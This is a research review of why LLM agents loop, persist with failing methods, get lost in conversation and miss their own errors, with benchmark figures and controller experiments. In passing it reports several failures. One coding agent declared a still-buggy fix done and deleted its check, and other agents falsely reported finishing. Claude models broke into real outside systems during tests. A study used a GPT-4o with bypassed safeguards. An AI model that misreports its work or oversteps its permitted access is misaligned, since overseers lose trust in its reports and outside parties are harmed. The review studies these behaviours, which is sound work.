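Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, and Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer as Sinha and colleagues showed it fewer turns. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past. An agent fixing a bug, however, may lose the record of what it has already tried.

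Sinha and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are weak evidence that earlier mistakes caused later ones, since an agent may repeat a mistake because whatever caused it the first time is still there.

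### Carrying an old error forward

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored the parts of a long task separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. It had to number each record, add two integers and indicate whether the record's code had appeared before.

The numbering had no errors in 8,000 steps, and the error rate for the sums stayed fairly steady. Recognition of repeated codes got worse, with the risk of a first error rising from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The risk still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history. That analysis included only five late errors on each of two machines, but it suggests that performance on long tasks can decline without self-conditioning.

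Serval then increased one record number in the history by ten, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. This isn't self-conditioning either, because the model made no new mistakes and added one each time, as the task required. A person would do the same with a hand counter that somebody had secretly advanced by ten.

Stating the correct number before every record corrected the count within two steps in all 20 runs. Repeated reminders also protected against distraction. When irrelevant text came before each record, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder, in none with it, and in 19 with neutral text of the same length instead. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again. The reminders came from a program that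 always had the correct number, and an agent doing real work often won't have such a program.

### Lost in conversation

In conversation, a model can also go wrong by answering before the user has fully explained the request. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will get three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour, so he gains only 12.

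Across 15 models and six kinds of task, splitting the instructions lowered scores by 39% on average. The models' best runs were only about 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
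| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeats all the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The fourth row is the most relevant here. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than it did when given everything in a single message, even though it had all the same information by the end. Its context also contained the earlier conversation, including its own attempts.

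Early wrong assumptions are one likely reason. In the programming and mathematics tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first proposed a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that premature answers contain guesses that conflict with what the user says later. Later answers also grew longer, as if the models were adding to old attempts instead of starting again. The timing result is only a correlation, and some problems may invite both early answers and wrong ones.

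Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect of a model's earlier replies more directly by sending the same user messages with and without them. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 of 48 mathematics problems with its replies in the context and 43 without them. Removing the replies raised Mistral 7B's score from 3 to 17 and Llama 4 Scout's from 41 to 46, though Llama's gain could be chance. Removing them also shortened the context, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mistakes. Mistral's failures often involved no wrong assumption. After asking for more information on earlier turns, it tended to ask again when it already had everything it needed.

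Reasoning helped with the running sum but not in conversation, where OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models. Longer reasoning lets a model redo an addition, but it doesn't reveal a requirement that the user hasn't mentioned yet. The reasoning models' replies were also about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

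In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the cause is a misunderstanding between user and model, not a lack of ability. The table supports their point about ability, since both models do well when they get the full instructions at once. Training can also remove most of the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to split instructions as they would to complete ones, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

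### When a fresh start helps

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with all their requirements in a single message. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) supports this with factual questions that three models had initially answered correctly. After further conversation, the models were told to answer from their own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. With the whole conversation still in context, the worst affected model gave 17 false answers out of 46, and the other two gave a few. In a fresh context, none of the three gave any false answers.

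A summary of the conversation can keep the information the user still needs. In Şenol's second study, models kept track of changing quantities, such as stock in a warehouse, over 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. Replacing the history with a summary of the current state kept accuracy more than 50 percentage points higher. A program wrote the summaries and they were always right, so they supplied the correct state as well as removing the models' earlier mistakes.

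Removing a mistake from the context doesn't prevent further mistakes that have another cause. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out that deleting a failed step restores exactly the context that produced it. The new context has to differ from the old one, preferably without quoting the failed action. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), 79% of agents' second attempts at visual puzzles ended in the same dead end as the first, and agents with the full history did no better than agents without it. These agents seem to produce the same plan from any starting point.

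### The same error in someone else's words

If visible mistakes cause further mistakes, the effect may depend on who appears to have made them. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the error was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected the statement when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there without correcting it.

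Tsui measured this *self-correction blind spot* by comparing how often a model reached the right answer in each case:

blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error / success after the user's error)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%.

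The models could evidently recognise many of these errors, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap. A simpler explanation is that "The answer is 3" looks like the end of a reply, so the model will most likely stop there, whereas it has to write something after a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own replies without "Wait" and 79.3% with it.

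Training data seems to be a major cause. Tsui found that words such as "wait" and "however" are rare in ordinary examples of good replies but very common in examples of reasoning. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Tsui planted these errors, and a model might never have made many of them itself. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had made themselves into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Showing a model its own work as somebody else's therefore helps only modestly. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a similar remedy, having a model review its work in a separate session, but doesn't measure the blind spot directly.

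Tsui's test for the blind spot changed something different from Xiao and Yu's dead-end searches, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Xiao and Yu kept the notes in the same place, changed only whether they described the work as the agent's own, and found no detectable difference. Tsui moved the error from one speaker's part of the chat to the other's, which also determined whether the model was finishing a reply or starting one. Tsui therefore makes claims about the speaker's role, not about authorship.

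The models' tasks also differed. A false sum is wrong as soon as it appears, but an agent whose search finds nothing useful hasn't made a false statement and only has to decide what to try next. A better test would put the same false statement in either one of the model's earlier replies or an earlier user message, then have the model begin a new reply in both cases.

### People who keep a discredited belief

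Psychologists call it *belief perseverance* when people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, gave them made-up scores, and then told them the scores meant nothing. Students given high scores still rated their own ability higher than students given low scores did. People who had only watched also kept their impressions of the students' ability, so protecting one's self-image can't be the whole cause.

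Later experiments by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross suggested that people keep believing something after the evidence for it is discredited partly because they still remember the reasons they thought of to explain it. Something similar may happen when a model builds on an early guess, since the material it added stays in the context after the user corrects the guess. However, the user can delete that material, which isn't possible with a person's reasons.

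People don't always hold on to false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed to argue for conspiracy theories. A debriefing afterwards lowered people's belief in them by 19.2 points on average, to below its starting level.

People are more likely to keep a view once they have stated it. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated Asch's experiment on judging lines, but had some people write down their own answers before hearing the group's. These people gave in to the group less often, even when nobody else would see what they had written. The effect therefore doesn't require an audience, though a private wish to be consistent could still contribute. Gemma 3 also kept its answers more often when it could see them, and Kumaran and colleagues found the same effect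 in a follow-up that tested whether it was merely copying.

A motive to defend oneself would predict some of what models do, such as leaving their own errors alone while correcting a user's, but not that the word "Wait" removes most of that difference. The running sum fits such a motive least well, because someone defending their arithmetic might stand by the old totals but would have no reason to get the next addition wrong. A tendency to continue the text in the context is enough to explain other results, including Mistral's repeated requests for information and Qwen3-8B's count that stayed ten too high.

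## Do agents notice that they are stuck and change course?

An agent sees a result after every action, so it should have better evidence that something is wrong than a model that reads only its own text. It can still miss that evidence. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* traces a web agent whose task was to cut a product's price by 10%. The agent started on the product's page in a shop's admin site, calculated the new price correctly and typed it in. It then had only to save the change. Instead it cut the price again, and it kept cutting until step 30, when its steps ran out. (If each cut took 10% off the price on the screen, ten cuts would leave about 35% of the original.)

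This agent's first move was right, so it had no bad choice to defend. It had apparently lost track of what it had done. It rewrote its plan at every step, and after the first cut the page looked much as it had at the start, with a price in a box and an instruction to reduce it by 10%. It could tell that it had already followed the instruction only from the record of its own actions. The agent behaved similarly in a task to raise a price.

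In another task, an agent had to find the walking time between two universities. It chose the right start, destination and means of travel, but never clicked "Go". According to its prompt, it had just carried out step 3 of its plan, but clicking "Go" was step 2. It then waited for results until its turns ran out. Like the earlier agent, which repeated a step it had finished, this one was wrong about how far it had got.

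### How often agents recover

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models recover after going wrong. A model must get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. At each step it sees the titles of up to 50 links and of the pages it has visited, but not its earlier reasoning. The shortest route takes three or four links in an easy game, five or six in a medium one, and seven or eight in a hard one. A game counts as containing a loop if the model visits any page more than once.

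| Difficulty | Model | Games with a loop | Share of those games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 62% |
| Medium | Kimi K2 | 73% | 29% |
| Medium | Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 17% |
| Hard | Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 10% |
| Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 12% |

Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B looped equally often, but Kimi K2 recovered much more often. In hard games, most models almost never recovered, and some kept returning to the same page. GPT-5 Nano averaged 7.1 visits to its most-visited page per hard game, and Kimi K2 averaged 6.2.

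The paper gives two recovery rates for Opus 4.5 in hard games, 12% in an appendix and 1% in the main text. The 1% figure can't be right, because Opus won 18 of the 100 hard games and only 8 of those 100 had no loop. At least 10 of its wins therefore came in games with a loop.

Ziomek and colleagues also report that models that loop more succeed less, but much of this link arises because failed games last longer, which leaves far more time to revisit a page. Gemini 3's successful easy games took about four steps on average, while a failed game always lasts 30. A model that is lost for any reason will therefore tend to loop. The definition of a loop is also broad, and includes going back from a dead end even when that is sensible.

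Ziomek and colleagues read the models' written reasoning in 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5, half of them failures, and found loops in about two thirds of the games. In nearly all of the games with loops, the model wrote that it was repeating itself. Many games still ended with the model going back and forth between neighbouring pages.

Sometimes the model was slow to notice that it was stuck but still solved the puzzle. In one game, Gemini 3 reached the Parthenon page at step 9 and chose the link to Athens because it might lead to the British Museum. At step 15 it was back at the Parthenon and chose Athens again for nearly the same reason. At step 26 it wrote that "the user" had been stuck in a loop around Athens, chose Ephesus instead, and solved the puzzle. Gemini 3 attributed its own moves to someone else, so it is unlikely to have repeated them out of a wish to justify them.

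We can't compare these recovery rates with people's because the only human results come from a set of puzzles easier than the easy games. On those puzzles, people succeeded 98.5% of the time and the three models tested succeeded every time.

### Three clicks on a missing link

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether agents notice repetition. They ran agents on test websites, searched the records for repeated actions, and checked by hand that the websites weren't at fault. They then cut each record off after the third repetition, or the sixth in more extreme cases, and asked various models for the next action.

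In one frozen record, an agent is looking for an order dated 19 April 2023. It has clicked the same link three times, although the link doesn't exist. Its stated reason was first to reach page 2 of the order history, then page 1, then page 2 again. A reader who saw only these reasons might think the agent was searching methodically.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the models' responses into three categories:

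- The model repeats the action and shows no awareness of the repetition.
- It acknowledges the repetition and tries something else.
- It tries something else without acknowledging the repetition.

They count the last type of response as incomplete, because the model may have changed its action by coincidence. In the order example, one such response switched to a different link only because the model now treated page 2 as the current page and was trying to reach page 1.

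The paper reports the share of responses in the first category and an average score. If an acknowledged change scores 1, an unacknowledged one ½ and a repetition 0, those two figures are enough to work out the rest:

acknowledged changes = 2 × average score − (1 − share of repetitions)

For GPT-4o this is 2 × 0.572 − (1 − 0.345), or about 49%. The table gives the results for four models.

| Model | Repeated the action | Changed and acknowledged it | Changed without acknowledging it |
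|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 72% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 59% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 49% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 38% | 3% |

These models usually changed course, and when they did, they mostly gave the repetition as a reason. The figures are approximate because another model sorted the responses, and it agreed with human raters only about 76% of the time across the benchmark. The test also stops after one action, so it can't show whether the new action helped. Many of the models were also given a record produced by a different model, which raises the same doubt as the planted dead-end searches discussed earlier.

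The categories also leave out cases where a model notices the repetition and repeats the action anyway, which is a serious gap because Ziomek and colleagues saw this often. Zhang and colleagues say that people, unlike their agents, change their behaviour after a few failed attempts, but they didn't test any people.

Exact repetition accounts for a minority of web agents' failures. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested three models on 104 tasks on live websites. For OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano, 10.4% of failures came from performing the same action more than three times. But 34.2% of all its actions changed nothing on the page, so an agent can waste many actions without triggering a check for repetition. The two measures can also rank models differently, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most repetition of the three but the smallest share of actions without effect,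 at 25.6%.

### Not noticing, misjudging and failing to switch

The price-cutting agent and the agent that kept clicking a missing link both show the first of the three faults described at the start, *not noticing*. This fault can also make an agent stop too soon. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a coding agent ran a script to check its repair, and the output still showed the bug. The agent concluded that the repair had worked, deleted the script and submitted the code.

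A game that Opus 4.5 lost is a clear case of *misjudging whether to continue*. The target was Sječevac, a village in Croatia, but Opus placed it in Serbia and worked through a series of Serbian towns. By step 15 it had reached the page for Croatia, yet it went back to Serbia because, it wrote, the village was there. Twelve steps among Serbian places without a trace of the village should have lowered its confidence, but it never reconsidered the country. Gemini 3, which had the right country, needed five links. Opus's actions varied, so this was closer to a human rathole than most action loops are.

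An agent can also change its method but keep the assumption that is causing the trouble. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) describes an agent that couldn't find a column in a table because the column's name contained an extra space. It switched to fetching a whole row, got an empty result, and kept failing until it reached its limit. D3 similarly tried many edits while believing that the bug was in asynchronous calls.

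*Deciding to switch but not managing it* is harder to establish. In another game, Opus 4.5 reached a page called Beri with only two links, one back to Beri and the other to "Berry", the fruit. Opus wrote that it had already been to Beri three times and that this seemed like a loop, but it chose Beri again because fruit seemed unlikely to lead to a village in India. On the next step it tried Berry, but ran out of steps before reaching the target.

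Opus had almost nothing to switch to, which fits the third fault, and it also misjudged the options it had. Berry was a poor choice, but it was the only link that might have helped, because Beri had already failed. The prompt told Opus to reply with the number of a link and gave it no way to give up. Aghzal and colleagues recommend letting agents signal that they are uncertain or need a new plan, instead of forcing them to act on the page at every step.

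Gemini 3 had more options in a game with the same target village, but treated them in much the same way. From step 8 to step 30, it mostly alternated between the pages for a town and its district headquarters. At step 14 it wrote that it would reassess, then chose the same link again. It dismissed the other links as unlikely to lead to the village. That was reasonable the first time, but after several failures, the link it kept choosing was no more promising than the others.

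### When the software keeps the loop going

Some loops would continue however the model had been trained, because the program around it keeps calling it. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that searches agents' source code for loops with no effective limit. In one project, a program requests a plan from a model. If the reply is in the wrong format and the program can't read it, the program discards the error and repeats the request, with no limit on attempts, time or cost.

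In another, an assistant published by NVIDIA, the program responds to an empty reply by adding the message "Respond with a real output." and calling the model again. Each failure makes the conversation longer, and if the replies stay empty, the loop never ends. In both cases the loop continues because of the code, so the sensible fix is to change the code.

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 of them (0.7%). They confirmed the faults by reading the code, so the figure doesn't measure how often the loops occur in use. It also excludes agents that make no progress for reasons that can't be seen in the code, such as the price-cutting agent. The true share of projects with unlimited loops is probably somewhat higher, because other methods found seven faults that the tool missed.

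The software can also affect how a model goes wrong. When gpt-5-nano had to write out each action in full, 34% of its actions were invalid, often because they referred to buttons that didn't exist. When it chose from a numbered list, only 2% were invalid, but an uncertain model tended to pick an arbitrary item. A count of invalid actions would make the second design look much better, even if the agent were just as uncertain about what to do.

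When an agent repeats a call, the software is responsible if the program would have made that call whatever the model replied. The model is at least partly responsible if it could have stopped or done something else and had the information to do so. The walking-directions agent falls between these cases because its prompt contained a misleading statement about its progress, but the page it was viewing showed no route.

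### Limits, restarts and new plans

A step limit ends most loops, and the popular toolkits for building agents provide one. All 68 faults that Hou and colleagues confirmed lacked a working limit. Developers leave limits out, set them badly or put them in the wrong place. For example, suppose an agent is limited to ten turns, but an outer program calls it again whenever its answer fails a check. Each call starts a new count, so the limit never stops the outer loop.

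Setting the limit is difficult because the right number depends on the model and the task. Lu and colleagues ran 34 small programming tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In one agent system, success rose quickly between the third and tenth rounds but barely rose after that. The stronger agent in the controller experiment described below took up to 52 steps in its successful trial runs. The counts aren't exactly comparable, but a limit that saves money with one model can stop another while it is still making progress.

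Loop detectors avoid this problem by stopping an agent only when it repeats itself. They work well for identical actions, but they would miss the search through Serbian towns. Lu and colleagues propose stopping agents early when the same errors keep returning, but they haven't tested this.

Restarting seems to help a little. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, five models each attempted 381 web tasks five times. All five models failed 188 of the tasks in the first round, and 158 of those were still unsolved after the fifth. Twenty more attempts per task solved only 30 more tasks. Another attempt helps if an agent was unlucky the first time, but most of these tasks seem to have needed something other than more attempts.

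Clearing the context without resetting the task can make things worse. An agent that found a price of $90 on the page and had no record of the original $100 could reasonably cut it again, to $81. Before restarting the agent, somebody would have to restore the old price or tell the agent that the cut was done. The summaries that helped models in long conversations similarly told them what had already been done.

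A new plan gives the second attempt something different to work from. When the agents received a written plan in advance, they solved 45 of the 158 remaining tasks at least once. But that total combines 39 set-ups, including those in which the agent rewrote its own plan, and each set-up was run five times, for 195 attempts per task. The best single set-up solved 10.7%.

An agent with a fixed plan also can't lose track while rewriting it. With a fixed list of steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 53% of its attempts at the tasks it could solve at all, compared with 39% when it rewrote the plan at every step. But it solved fewer different tasks with the fixed list, 5.7% instead of 9.5%. GPT-4.1 mini did equally well either way. These percentages represent only a handful of tasks, so they are weak evidence about how often an agent should revisit its plan.

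Aghzal and colleagues had agents replan only after a failure. They used gpt-5-nano to check whether the agent had completed each part of the task, even when gpt-5-nano was itself the agent. If a part kept failing, the agent either repaired its plan or wrote a new one. One round of replanning raised success substantially for gpt-5-nano but hardly at all for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replanning also gave the agents another chance to act, and the comparison doesn't show how much the extra chance alone would have helped.

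An agent can also leave a loop without making progress. When gpt-5-nano was stuck, it often ran a web search or went directly to a web address. About a third of those addresses didn't exist, and 16.7% of all its actions took place outside the website it was supposed to use. A count of loops would improve each time the agent left one this way.

### Why outside advice raised costs

Since agents often fail to act on what they notice, another model, a controller, could watch and tell them when to change course. Vats (2026) tested this in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* in October 2026, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 working at the command line. The program consulted the controller after repeated failures, after a repeated command or result, every ten steps, and whenever the agent said it had finished. The controller could tell the agent to continue, investigate, recover or check its work, or it could abandon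 the run.

Vats compared four controllers with a set-up that had none. The first controller followed fixed rules, and the second was the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. The third, Jev, is a cheap model that chooses from a list and gives each option a probability. The fourth chose at random, picking each option as often as Jev had in earlier trials. Each set-up attempted each of 21 tasks three times.

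| Controller | Attempts that passed | Cost per attempt | Requests to check work, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | none |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.30 |
| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 | 0.51 |
| Random choices | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.33 |

Jev raised the cost of a typical task by 19% and left the pass rate unchanged. The differences in pass rate between the set-ups are all small enough to be due to chance, and 21 tasks are too few to rule out that Jev lowered the pass rate by about 11 percentage points or raised it by about 13. The evidence on cost is stronger, since 15 of the 21 tasks cost more with Jev. Almost none of the extra money was spent on Jev itself.

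The main reason is that the agent was usually right when it said it had finished. Without a controller, it reported finishing in 53 of 63 attempts, and 46 of those passed. Vats later showed Jev the same 53 moments, and Jev called for more checking at 29 of them, including 23 from runs that had passed. Jev's judgement was quite good, since it doubted six of the seven failed runs, but even a good judge will send back a lot of correct work when most of the work is correct.

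Identifying the bad runs also wasn't enough to repair them. The controller's messages were fixed texts that never mentioned a command, a file or a test, so an agent that had already judged its work correct was told only to look again. Less than half of the extra cost came after the first request to look again. The rest came from longer runs in general, which fits the fact that Jev told the agent to investigate or recover at about a third of the other decision points.

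No controller chose to abandon a run in any of the 315 attempts, although abandoning was the only option meant to save money and the random controller couldn't choose it. All 15 attempts at one task, make-doom-for-mips, ran until they hit the time limit or the $1 spending cap. Sonnet 5.5 also doesn't seem to have retried commands as crudely as older agents did. The fixed rules would have abandoned a run after four failed commands in a row, once it had used 40% of its steps. No run met those conditions, but an agent can make no progress even when most of its commands run without an error.

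It is hard to judge when to give up. Vats found that, among the runs without a controller, 64% of the moments at which a controller would have judged progress came from runs that later failed. Abandoning every run at such a moment would have been right more often than not, partly because failing runs last longer and produce more of these moments. But it would also have ended many runs that went on to pass. Jev's estimates barely distinguished the runs that failed from those that passed.

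In *Sentry*, by contrast, help made agents much more likely to recover, but it was specific to the problem and went to agents that a monitor had already flagged as failing. Vats's controllers gave general advice, much of it to an agent that was doing well. Together, the studies suggest that advice should be rare and specific, although nobody has compared general and specific advice on the same agent.

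### Persistence in late 2026

The rates in the older tests probably make today's best models look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer versions have replaced even the most recent models in LLM-WikiRace. As of December 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires recovering from many failed commands and wrong guesses.

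An agent that finishes a long task may still have spent hours on a bad approach, as people do. Pass rates and loop counts don't measure how quickly an agent changes course. To measure that, researchers would have to record when the evidence first favoured a change and when the agent made one.

Without a controller, Sonnet 5.5 failed 17 of its 63 attempts. In seven of these it said it had finished when it hadn't, and in the other ten it was still working when it reached a limit. Some of those ten may have been close to succeeding rather than persisting unreasonably. But neither the agent nor the controllers ever decided that a task was beyond the agent.

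### Keeping a method and keeping a goal

All of this concerns agents that stick to a *method* for too long. An agent can also try one method after another but keep pursuing a *goal* after it should have stopped. The price-cutting agent had only the first problem, repeating an action that took it further from what the user wanted.

Anthropic described the second kind in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. During security tests, Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

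These models had evidence that they should stop and gave it too little weight, so in the terms used earlier they misjudged whether to continue. They may still have judged *p*, the chance of success, correctly. An approach can be likely to work and still be wrong because it harms other people. The rule for when to continue accounts for that harm only if the agent counts it against continuing, and an agent that considers only its own task will leave it out.

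People can also change their method while keeping the same goal. When the wind shifted, the crew of Flight 1420 changed runways but still aimed to land at Little Rock that night.

The distinction matters for training because a remedy for one kind could make the other worse. Teaching a model to try something new after every failure should help it leave the page for Beri. The same habit would be dangerous if the model treated a restriction as another failed attempt and looked for a way around it. Standard loop measures wouldn't detect this problem, since an agent that gets around a restriction doesn't repeat itself.

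Researchers could test whether an agent responds appropriately to different obstacles by giving it two versions of the same task. In one version, a tool is broken and another would work. In the other, the tool's owner has refused permission to use it. A good agent would switch tools in the first version and stop or ask in the second.
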